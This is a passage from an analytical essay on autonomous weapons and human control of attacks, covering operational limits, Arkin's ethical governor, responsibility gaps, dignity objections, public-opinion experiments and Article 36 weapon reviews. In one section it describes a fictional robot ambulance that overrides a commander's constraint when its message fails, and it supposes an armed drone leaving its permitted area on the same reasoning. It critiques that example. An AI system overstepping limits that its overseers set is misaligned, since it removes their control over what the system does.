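Protected objects are those the law forbids attacking, such as civilian vehicles. Suppose a drone searches 10 square kilometres, each containing two civilian vehicles, and has a 0.5% chance of attacking each one it meets. (All numbers in this section's calculations are invented.) It meets 20 civilian vehicles per sortie, so the force should expect ten wrongful attacks in 100 sorties. Restricting the drone to 1 square kilometre would reduce the expected number to one.

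This treats the search as a single quick pass. More traffic arrives if the drone stays longer, so the last two rows of the table assume that 30 more civilian vehicles enter the smaller area every hour.

| Limits | Civilian vehicles met per sortie | Wrongful attacks expected in 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km², one pass | 20 | 10 |
| 1 km², one pass | 2 | 1 |
| 1 km², one hour | 32 | 16 |
| 1 km², five minutes | 4.5 | about 2 |

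Spending an hour over the small area is worse than making one pass over the large one. The drone's software and aim are the same in every row, and the calculation does not use its CEP.

### What each limit prevents

The ICRC (2021) asked states to adopt binding limits on the autonomous weapons it did not want banned. These limits would cover target types, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and a person's ability to supervise and deactivate the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, had already grouped such measures into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment, and human supervision. A force can set most of these limits before launch, and each affects a different part of the risk.

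*Target type* mainly affects the chance that the weapon will attack any given civilian object. The ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as radars, warships and tanks. Their legal status is relatively stable, and few civilian objects look like them. By contrast, a weapon sent after utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Requiring a match on more sensors also reduces the chance of a mistake, but only if they measure something that differs between the target and the civilian object. A bulldozer is metal, loud and heavy, so it can pass all three tests in Wood's example.

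A limit on *area* reduces the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters and lets the commander find out what is in the area before she launches. The limit works only while the drone locates itself correctly. If the enemy sends the drone a false satellite signal, it may search the next valley while its software registers no breach of the boundary. A reviewer should ask whether the drone stops attacking when its position is uncertain.

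A limit on *duration* also reduces the number of encounters, as the table shows, and leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date.

The *number of attacks* matters most when something has gone wrong. A loitering munition can strike only once, but a drone with several bombs, or a swarm, can repeat the same mistake until it runs out of weapons or targets.

The *absence of civilians* is the most effective limit where it is possible, because it brings the first term of the formula close to zero. It is easiest to achieve on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. On land, forces use fences, warning signs and exclusion zones. But an order to leave doesn't prove that everyone has left, and people who stay behind because they are old or ill keep their legal protection.

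*Self-deactivation* ends the search when the time runs out, even if the link has failed. Without it, a weapon that waits for a target can behave like a landmine, which the ICRC counts as a crude autonomous weapon. Designers also have to decide what happens to the warhead, because a drone that destroys itself over a village street when its time runs out may still kill someone.

*Recall* is the only limit here that lets a person respond to something nobody foresaw. But it needs a working link and someone who notices the problem in time, so it is least dependable against an enemy who jams communications. A force that relies on recall should set the other limits as if recall will fail.

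### When every drone has the same fault

The estimate of ten wrongful attacks in 100 sorties is an average. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in 500 such campaigns would have more than 20. But the drones all run the same software, so one fault can affect every sortie.

Suppose a new software version has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a fault that makes it attack 10% of the civilian vehicles it meets, and makes no mistakes without that fault. The average chance of a wrongful attack is still 0.5% per vehicle, and the expected total over 100 sorties is still ten. But there is now a 95% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 5% chance of about 200, if the drones carry enough munitions. A commander who would accept ten mistakes might refuse a 1 in 20 chance of 200.

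The average may also be too low, because the enemy can find a weakness the trials missed and use it against every drone. The ICRC lists hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons these systems are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Limiting the number of drones and attacks reduces the harm. If the force launches ten drones and inspects the results before launching more, the faulty version causes about 20 wrongful attacks instead of 200. If each drone may also attack only once, it causes at most ten. Both figures assume that somebody recognises the dead as civilians before more drones are launched, which American forces checking strikes from the air often failed to do.

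### A ship's gun and a drone over a road

Suppose a ship's anti-missile gun, such as the Phalanx, and a loitering munition both strike within a metre of whatever their software aims at, and both would wrongly attack 0.5% of the civilian objects they encountered. They are equally precise and equally good at recognising targets, but they are used in very different places.

| | Ship's gun on the open sea | Loitering munition over a road |
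|---|---|---|
| What it may attack | Fast objects heading for the ship | Vehicles that look military |
| Civilian objects within reach | Almost none | Traffic all day |
| Time in automatic mode | Usually short | Possibly hours |
| Time available for a decision | Seconds | Often minutes |
| Cost of holding fire | The ship and its crew | A target that may escape |

If the gun's radar picks up a missile 3 kilometres away that is flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has ten seconds to stop it. Requiring a sailor to approve each shot would protect hardly any civilians and could get everyone on board killed. When the munition is over the road, requiring approval protects many more people, and waiting usually does less harm. It is therefore reasonable to let the gun fire without approval for each shot, under a supervisor who can switch it off, but to require a person to approve each of the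 munition's targets.

That conclusion holds for the gun only on the open sea. In a harbour or near an airport, civilian aircraft would be within reach and the shells might land on houses. The Patriot shootdowns also show that a system built to stop missiles can kill friendly pilots.

It is unclear how much supervision such guns now receive. Wood writes that missile defences often run with no person in or on the loop, whereas the ICRC says that operators watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Both may be describing the same practice, since a sailor with ten seconds to use a switch is present but may not be able to act in time.

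### Rules that vary with the weapon and its task

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, turn this kind of comparison into a set of rules. Amoroso is a professor of international law and Tamburrini a philosopher of science. They want a person to do three jobs whatever the weapon: catch failures that the machine's own safeguards miss, remain someone a court can hold responsible, and make sure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. How closely she must be involved depends on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

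1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an if-then rule. Level 4 may be enough if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles and operates in a sufficiently predictable setting. Level 3 could be enough for a planned attack on a known target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough against people in a place without civilians, because the operator can still check whether someone is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour all make a weapon less predictable,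 which strengthens the case for levels 1 and 2.

Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject most of what Wood defends. They call level 5 with advance limits "boxed autonomy" and think it insufficient unless the box is so small that the commander really chooses the target. A salvo of missiles fired at one specific line of tanks passes this test, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The original Brimstone fails it because it searched for any target inside a box the operator had drawn, though they admit the case is borderline.

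This model has a practical advantage over the ICRC's list because its strict default covers weapons nobody has thought of yet. It also allows the most useful kind of autonomy in Ukraine, since a drone that follows a vehicle the pilot has already chosen stays at level 1 after the link fails. Its weakness is that every exception needs international agreement. States took more than a decade to agree on even the basic elements of a definition, and navies will keep using their missile defences while states negotiate.

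### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that requiring constant human control wastes the advantages of autonomy, and fails anyway when the enemy cuts the communications link. It proposes adapting "mission command", the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and letting them decide how. A commander would give the machine her intent, its limits and instructions about when to report back. Responsibility would rest with the whole system of training, testing and command around the machine.

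Devitt used the phrase in 2023, before their paper, for a narrower idea modelled on the advance directives patients use to state what treatment they would accept. A commander would specify well-bounded actions for a range of situations. Such instructions are closer to the limits described above than a general statement of intent is.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to stay concealed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves it afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery.

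The ambulance example is a poor model for weapons, although the vehicle's choice seems sensible. The vehicle couldn't reach the person who had set a constraint, so it relaxed the constraint on the grounds that this served her wider purpose. An armed drone that did the same might leave its permitted area because its commander intended to destroy the enemy's column. Delaying the ambulance could lead to a death, whereas a drone that waits or goes home usually loses only a target. Mission command also relies on a subordinate who shares the commander's understanding of the situation, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines. A force could still use their approach for weapons if it let software choose the route and timing but made it impossible for the software to override the limits on attacks.

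### When the facts change after launch

Even limits that the software cannot override depend on what the commander knew when she set them. The ICRC warns that a change of circumstances can invalidate her judgement. For example, the enemy may be using a civilian lorry when the weapon takes off but return it to its owner before the weapon strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, long enough for the enemy to move one next to a school. For this reason they criticise a Dutch proposal to treat control at the planning stage as sufficient. They think such control may work for targets that a force has mapped in advance, but not for those that turn up during the mission. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* states that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control in use.

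Proportionality is especially hard to judge in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change. A bus may stop beside the target. Destroying a tank can matter a great deal before an assault but very little once the enemy has withdrawn. On this view, somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage at the time of the strike.

The ICRC's 2026 paper instead holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because the law requires people to make the assessment and activation is their last chance to make it. This makes the commander's task harder, because she has to judge every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for changes she can reasonably foresee. If hitting a lorry outside the village clinic would cause excessive harm, she may not launch unless her limits rule that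 strike out, even if the average over all the possible strikes is favourable.

Wood replies that circumstances can change with any weapon, even while a bullet is in the air. He argues that people control the actions and processes they set in motion, but never fully control the results. Soldiers also fire long-range artillery and missiles that need no further guidance, and few people think that inherently wrong. He accepts that attackers must take greater precautions as the gap between launch and strike widens. He refers readers to other authors on proportionality itself.

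Some delay between launch and strike is unavoidable, but its length greatly affects the risk to civilians. Suppose nobody is near a parked military vehicle at launch, and in each minute there is a 1% chance that a civilian arrives and stays. The chance that someone is there when the weapon strikes is under 0.02% after a bullet's one-second flight, about 10% after ten minutes, 45% after an hour and over 99% after nine hours. Despite the small uncertainty, a person who fires a bullet can rely on what she saw, but a person who launches a weapon that searches for nine hours cannot.

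A commander might justify letting the Altius above the village search one stretch of road for ten minutes if she has just watched that road and allows only one attack, against a tank. She could hardly justify letting it search the whole district for an afternoon on the same information. If the limits needed to keep her judgement valid are so tight that the drone would rarely find a target, the force needs a working link and a person to approve the target, or it has to give up the attack.

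## Decide whether accuracy can replace human judgement

Suppose that trials one day show a drone recognising targets better than soldiers do, in the places where a force wants to send it. Some defenders of autonomy would then see no reason for a person to approve its attacks. They argue roughly as follows, where "accurately" means striking lawful targets and sparing everyone else:

1. Robots can attack more accurately than soldiers.
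2. A force should use the means that harm the fewest civilians.
3. A person's approval adds no accuracy.
4. So the force may drop the approval.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that human approval serves no purpose other than improving accuracy. Trials can settle the first and third premises for a given weapon, but not this one. Some opponents would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

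### Arkin's robot soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known defender of the first premise. The publisher of his *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* quotes his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He doesn't expect robots to be perfect, but argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that they could still reduce civilian deaths if they did better than people.

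A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. It doesn't feel anger or want revenge. Arkin also thinks it could avoid the Vincennes crew's mistake of distorting new evidence to fit what they already expected.

To show how low the human standard can be, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Fewer than half of either group agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. According to *Warfare*, which gives the same figures without naming its source, up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The survey asked whether people agreed that they would report it, so those percentages probably include some undecided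 respondents.

The survey is good evidence that fear and anger affect how soldiers treat civilians, since the angriest respondents were also more likely to report mistreating them. It is weaker evidence that robots would make fewer wrongful attacks, because it recorded what troops on the ground said about themselves and didn't count attacks. Also, the main problem in Afghanistan was misidentification, which can happen without anger.

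Remote control also provides part of what Arkin wants, since a distant operator has no reason to fear for her own life and can still approve each attack.

Emotions sometimes save people, too. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers and helped get some villagers out. A robot without feelings wouldn't have joined the massacre out of rage, but it might have killed the villagers if its commanders had classified them all as enemies.

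### The ethical governor

Arkin's answer is to build the refusal into the machine. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe software that sits between the robot's ordinary control system and its weapons. It works roughly like this:

1. The control system proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares what the robot's sensors report with a list of constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a logical form that the software can check and a description in words.
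3. The governor withholds permission if the attack breaks any prohibition. It also withholds permission if no rule positively requires the attack, so the default is to hold fire.
4. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to civilians for the military purpose. If no option is acceptable, the robot doesn't fire.
5. When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the planning software, which can try another plan, and tells the operator which constraint the attack might break.

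In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location. Arkin's team took the idea from a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, where people had made the same decision without the software. An American drone filmed Taliban fighters at what seemed to be a funeral, and American forces held their fire.

The governor could stop an attack that a vengeful soldier would make, or one that breaks a clear rule about where attacks are allowed. But it depends on the labels it receives. If the recognition software had classed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul as a car bomb, the governor would have applied its rules as if it were one. It also needs someone to decide, in numbers, how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given target.

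Even Arkin's design keeps a role for people. Its abstract, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, describes a mechanism for telling operators that they are ultimately responsible for deploying the system. A force could also use the governor as an extra check on a weapon whose attacks a person approves. The US Army funded the work from 2006, though Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use it. In a later paper, Arkin argued that an outright ban would be premature, but he said only that such machines "may be possible to ultimately create".

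A fair test of the first premise would also need to compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability with a person's, because people choose when and where to use the machine. For example, a careless commander could make a reliable autonomous weapon more dangerous than a mediocre rifleman.

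### What the duty to spare civilians covers

The second premise is close to the existing duty of precautions. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, applied this duty to autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that the law doesn't forbid such weapons as a class. Even one that can't tell soldiers from civilians could be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, if no civilians are there. Whether a weapon is lawful then depends on the particular use and on the people who decide on it.

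On this reading, the duty may require a commander to use whichever weapon, autonomous or under human control, would harm fewer civilians without any military disadvantage. The argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that autonomy is always illegal, but it does not justify dropping human approval in general.

The United States made the humanitarian case to the CCW's expert group in its 2018 paper on the benefits of emerging technologies. It listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

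- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves;
- better information about where civilians are;
- better estimates of an attack's effects;
- more accurate identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets;
- less need to fire at once in self-defence.

Only the fourth benefit could involve letting the machine choose the target, and even then a person could approve what the software has identified. The other four are available with a person approving every attack. The list is a good argument for putting more software into weapons, but it supports removing people much less than its length suggests.

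A force also has a separate duty to its own soldiers. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk for a good end if a less risky means would achieve it just as well. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person can, an officer needs a reason to send the person. Strawser concluded that a military fighting a just war has a duty to use remotely controlled drones instead of piloted aircraft when the drones can do the job as well.

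Strawser's argument depends on other things being equal, and it supports moving a pilot from the cockpit to a distant ground station, where she can still make the decision. Removing her approval after that makes her no safer. It can make others safer when approval requires a person near the target, such as a soldier who has to keep a laser on it. In such cases, Strawser's duty gives a reason for autonomy, and a reviewer has to weigh the risk to the soldier against the risk to civilians.

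Strawser did not think the duty settled the question of autonomy. In 2015, he, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argued that even a robot whose decisions were as good as a person's, or better, could not make them for the right reasons, and that this counts morally against using one.

### Could the law require the more accurate weapon?

Suppose a force wants to stop military vehicles using a road that also carries civilian traffic. Over a month it could expect the following results. (The numbers are invented.)

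| Option | Military vehicles destroyed | Civilian vehicles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Average crews without recognition software | 60 | 12 |
| Autonomous drones | 80 | 6 |
| The same drones, with a person approving each target | 75 | 2 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |

A manufacturer would probably compare the second row with the first. The autonomous drones destroy more military vehicles than the crews and half as many civilian ones, which can make it seem irresponsible, even unlawful, to keep using the crews. Another option, in the third row, is to use the drones but keep approval. Without approval, they destroy five more military vehicles and four more civilian ones.

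The law supports the comparison with the best feasible option, because attackers must take every feasible precaution, even if they already do better than average. If a person can approve the targets in time, a force needs a reason to leave that person out. If jamming makes approval impossible, the option in the third row is unavailable, and the force has to choose between the crews, the autonomous drones and waiting.

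The comparison should include holding fire, because proportionality and the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt apply however badly the alternatives perform. An attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful even if another weapon would cause twice as much. But holding fire can also endanger civilians, since the vehicles may be on their way to shell a town. A force can count the people an attack would save there if it has evidence that those particular vehicles are going to the town.

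International humanitarian law could therefore oblige a commander to use an autonomous weapon in some attacks. This would apply only if she had the weapon, its use was practicable, and there was good evidence that it would harm fewer civilians in that attack than any other feasible option with a similar military result. Many military lawyers take much the same view of guided bombs. They don't accept a general duty to use them, but think the duty of precautions can require their use in a particular attack if the force has them.

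Such a duty would not support a general policy of dropping human approval. It would have to be shown again for each kind of place and each new version of the software. The current evidence from Ukraine doesn't come close to showing it, because the published hit rates mostly concern drones following targets that people chose.

### What approval can add

The third premise can be true of a particular supervisor, such as a tired reviewer with automation bias. But this reflects how the force organised its review, and it supports dropping human approval only if better working conditions wouldn't help.

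Human approval also gives the person deciding a chance to spare someone they could lawfully kill. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

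Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, and a trial that measured accuracy would count that as a miss. Someone who values such mercy can object that the trial leaves out part of what human judgement is for. The best answer is that discretion also lets people be cruel within the law, and that the spared soldier may kill somebody the next day. Commanders could program some restraint into a machine, for instance by forbidding it to attack people who are bathing or asleep, but they would have to think of each case beforehand, and Orwell probably would not have foreseen his.

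### Sharkey's doubts about telling soldiers from civilians

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, call an objection "contingent" if it depends on the limits of current technology, and "non-contingent" if it would remain however good the technology became. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's main objection is mostly contingent. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that machines lack three things they would need to tell fighters from civilians: good enough sensors and vision, a definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code, and the common sense to understand what people are doing. The definition is missing because the 1977 protocol defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants.

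The first gap has narrowed since 2012, although a camera that can outline a lorry still can't show whose it is. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply to the second that a network learns from examples without a written definition, much as soldiers do. The third gap is the most serious in a town, where fighters and civilians may look the same and differ only in what they are doing. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, distinguishes buffer zones with no civilians, front lines and cities, and considers cities by far the hardest setting. If a machine did as well as the best supervised crews in realistic trials in a city, this objection would be much weaker there.

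Sharkey also distinguished an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and angle that will do the least damage around the target, which software can calculate. The hard one is deciding whether the target is worth any civilian lives at all. Better sensors can improve the estimate of how many people will die, but they can't measure how much destroying a bridge would help next week's campaign. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that commanders can set acceptable levels of civilian harm in advance and update them. Whether this works depends on how long those levels stay valid after launch, so greater accuracy solves only part of the problem.

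### Who is responsible for the remaining mistakes?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and he considered who that could be. The programmers may have warned the military that a machine that makes its own choices will sometimes choose badly. The commander couldn't predict or control what the machine chose. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. If it would be unfair to blame any of them, he concluded, it is wrong to send the machine.

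Greater accuracy reduces the number of deaths that somebody has to answer for, but it can make it harder to hold anyone responsible for those that still occur. A commander who launches a poorly tested drone into a market is plainly reckless. If the drone has an excellent record and she has set sensible limits, but it still kills a family, she has probably done nothing wrong, and a court is unlikely to convict her.

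*Warfare* replies that today's weapons are tools, and that the person who decided to use one is a better candidate for blame than the weapon is. Sparrow's argument best fits a future machine that really makes its own choices. Marcus Schulzke, as summarised by Rosendorf and colleagues, adds that soldiers already act within limits set by their superiors, so armies are used to sharing responsibility. Commanders and programmers would be held responsible for whatever they failed to do to prevent the harm.

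GIGA thinks shared responsibility is the problem, because programmers, manufacturers and commanders each understand only part of the system. It is right that responsibility can get lost between them. But part of its argument is that learning systems change unpredictably after deployment, and by its own account this is true only of software that keeps learning in use. A force can avoid that problem by freezing the software before launch.

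Even when a human approves a strike, nobody may be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A commander approved the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished nobody for it. Opponents of autonomy can reply that a court could at least have tried the commander if the facts had been worse. That difference is real, but smaller than the term "responsibility gap" suggests.

Closing the responsibility gap requires institutions more than better sensors. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, built a prototype that advises operators of their responsibility before a mission. A state could go further by requiring a named commander to accept the tested error rate in writing and by compensating victims without making them prove fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states be liable in roughly this way for what she calls war torts.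 These measures would satisfy critics who want victims to have a remedy, but not those who think a wrongful death requires a person to blame.

### Killing and human dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine. On his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, and a machine that follows a procedure doesn't consider anything. Human Rights Watch develops the argument in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which covers policing as well as war. The organization contends that a machine can't grasp the value of a human life, and that autonomous weapons would also threaten the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and a remedy. Campaigners put the argument more briefly, saying that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points" (quoted in Lushenko,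 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*).

If this is right, a perfect hit rate makes no difference, because even an enemy soldier who was a lawful target would have a complaint about the way he was killed.

Critics reply that the dead may not care whether a human or a machine chose them, and that "dignity" is too vague to decide anything. They also point out that human soldiers often kill without any of the reflection that Asaro asks for. Artillery gunners, for example, kill people they never see, and few states want to ban artillery for that reason.

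The comparison with artillery shows that the law has never required anyone to consider each death individually. It is less effective against the claim that a person should decide on each attack, since the gunner's commander chose to fire at that place and time. A weapon launched at one column of tanks is similar to artillery in this respect, but a drone that spends hours looking for people who resemble fighters is not. The objection from dignity therefore seems strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area, and it barely applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

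Defenders of human approval also have to say what they would give up for it. Suppose the numbers in the table were reversed, so that the drones destroyed two civilian vehicles on their own and six with a person approving. Someone who still insists on approval accepts the loss of four more civilian vehicles, and anyone inside them, so that a person makes each decision. Some people sincerely hold this view, just as many would oppose torture even if it saved lives. But they should be willing to defend it when the machine makes fewer mistakes, and many campaigners avoid the question by assuming that it will make more.

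### The risk of easier wars

The last objection is that autonomous weapons could lead states to fight more often. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that these weapons make it politically easier at home to attack a weaker country, because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers die. Between equal powers, they could encourage small conflicts that then grow. These risks don't depend on whether the weapons hit civilians, so better accuracy wouldn't remove them. It might even increase them by making wars easier to defend in public.

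Strawser counts putting fewer soldiers at risk as a moral gain, but the objection here is that lower risk to soldiers makes going to war easier. Both points can be correct. But a remotely controlled drone also keeps its pilot out of danger, so most of this objection applies to standoff weapons in general. Removing human approval of each target adds to the objection mainly by letting a government fight with fewer operators and continue when the enemy jams its communication links. A person who approves each target makes individual attacks more careful but doesn't decide whether the country goes to war.

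### Whether accuracy changes public support

Campaigners often cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate the "dictates of public conscience", a phrase in the 1977 protocol that some lawyers treat as a legal limit on weapons. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports an Ipsos poll of 18,795 people, in which 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. In India, 50% were in favour and 37% opposed. The question didn't mention accuracy, so respondents had to imagine how well the weapons would work.

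In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues ran an experiment with 999 American adults to find out whether accuracy matters. The participants read about a fictional United Nations mission against Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. The researchers varied the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked participants which drone they preferred.

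| Risk of misidentification, as described | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

Only the 7% is a published percentage. The others are calculated from the reported odds ratios between successive rows (2.0, 10.2 and 1.2), and are approximate because the statistical models may have included other variables. The last increase was not statistically significant.

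A modest advantage in accuracy changed most people's preference, and a much bigger one had little further effect. About a third still wanted the remote-controlled drone even when it was much more likely to hit civilians. For them, accuracy doesn't seem to replace a human decision, although some may not have believed the figures.

Part of the initial aversion arose because people expected the autonomous drone to make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 people estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. When participants in the main experiment explained their choice in their own words, they often said that a human pilot would be better at telling civilians from insurgents.

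Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone, which is weak evidence that people don't care about responsibility. In another sample of 1,037, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. In the same sample, 41% considered being killed by the computer program less ethical, yet 71% saw no difference in human dignity between the drones. Many people apparently share part of Asaro's intuition without describing it as he does.

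In an earlier experiment of this kind, Michael Horowitz had found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when they offered more military benefit than the alternatives. The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that he had primed people to think about usefulness and ignore morality, so he had measured when people set aside their moral concerns. Horowitz accepted in his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that Carpenter's own survey had been persuasive about the public's general view.

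Her criticism partly applies to the Boko Haram experiment too. All its participants, even those who saw no risk figures, read that the strike might wrongly target civilians, and none could choose to call it off. The warning may be one reason so many of them mentioned mistakes when they explained their choice. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found both kinds of opposition in two American surveys. Moral conviction was common, but some people's views depended on results, especially whether the weapons protected civilians.

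The pattern probably isn't only American. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the approach in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal*. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which gives no effect sizes. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the choice of Boko Haram may not have distorted the earlier result much. Overall support was highest in China.

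*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent study, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The study didn't vary accuracy, so it can't show whether accuracy affects people's views.

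Even the least popular system averaged at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except the United Kingdom, where it averaged 3.89. The paper elsewhere gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put even the British average above it. The question described a defensive system, so people might well be less willing to accept a drone that hunts for targets.

People who believed that AI benefits society were much more likely to approve of the autonomous system, with a standardised effect of 0.74. Objecting in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions had a weaker, negative association with approval (−0.17). These are correlations, and the measure of benefits covered things like economic growth and crisis planning, but not sparing civilians. Someone impressed by AI at work may assume that it also recognises targets well.

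None of these studies can show that dropping human approval is right, since majorities can be wrong about whom it is permissible to kill. But they suggest that a government could win support for dropping it by publishing a low error rate. Participants in the Boko Haram experiment couldn't check the figures they read, and most voters couldn't check the government's figures either.

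## Follow the national approval rules

Some officials have to check a weapon's error rate, which voters can't do. Most states have agreed to review the legality of every new weapon, and the United States also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. Under either procedure, officials can block a weapon or attach conditions to it, but neither procedure requires a person to approve each attack.

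### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India are not, though the American military has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

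The reviewers, usually military lawyers, check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it would cause needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether they can limit its effects. They judge the weapon by how the force expects to use it, not by every possible misuse. They may approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. A commander can still use an approved weapon unlawfully, so she has to judge whether her own attacks are proportionate.

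Each state reviews its own weapons, no outside body checks the result, and the state doesn't have to publish it. Many parties have no regular review procedure that outsiders know of.

For a guided bomb, the reviewers can largely rely on tests of where it lands and how far the blast reaches, because a person will choose the target. When software chooses the target, they also need its error rates in each place where the force will use it. The hypothetical detector's detections were 98% correct on one road and 32% correct on another, so the reviewers could reasonably approve it for the first road and reject it for the second.

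A single review also doesn't suit software that developers keep retraining, since each new version can make mistakes that the approved one didn't. But if lawyers repeat the whole review after every update, the delay may leave the force fighting with older software that decoys can already fool.

One compromise is to approve a range of versions. Developers may then retrain the model as long as the target types and places stay the same and each new version passes fresh trials. Showing that errors are very rare would still take thousands of new trials for each version. Software that keeps learning after launch can't meet the trial requirement, because the version that will choose the target doesn't exist when the trials end.

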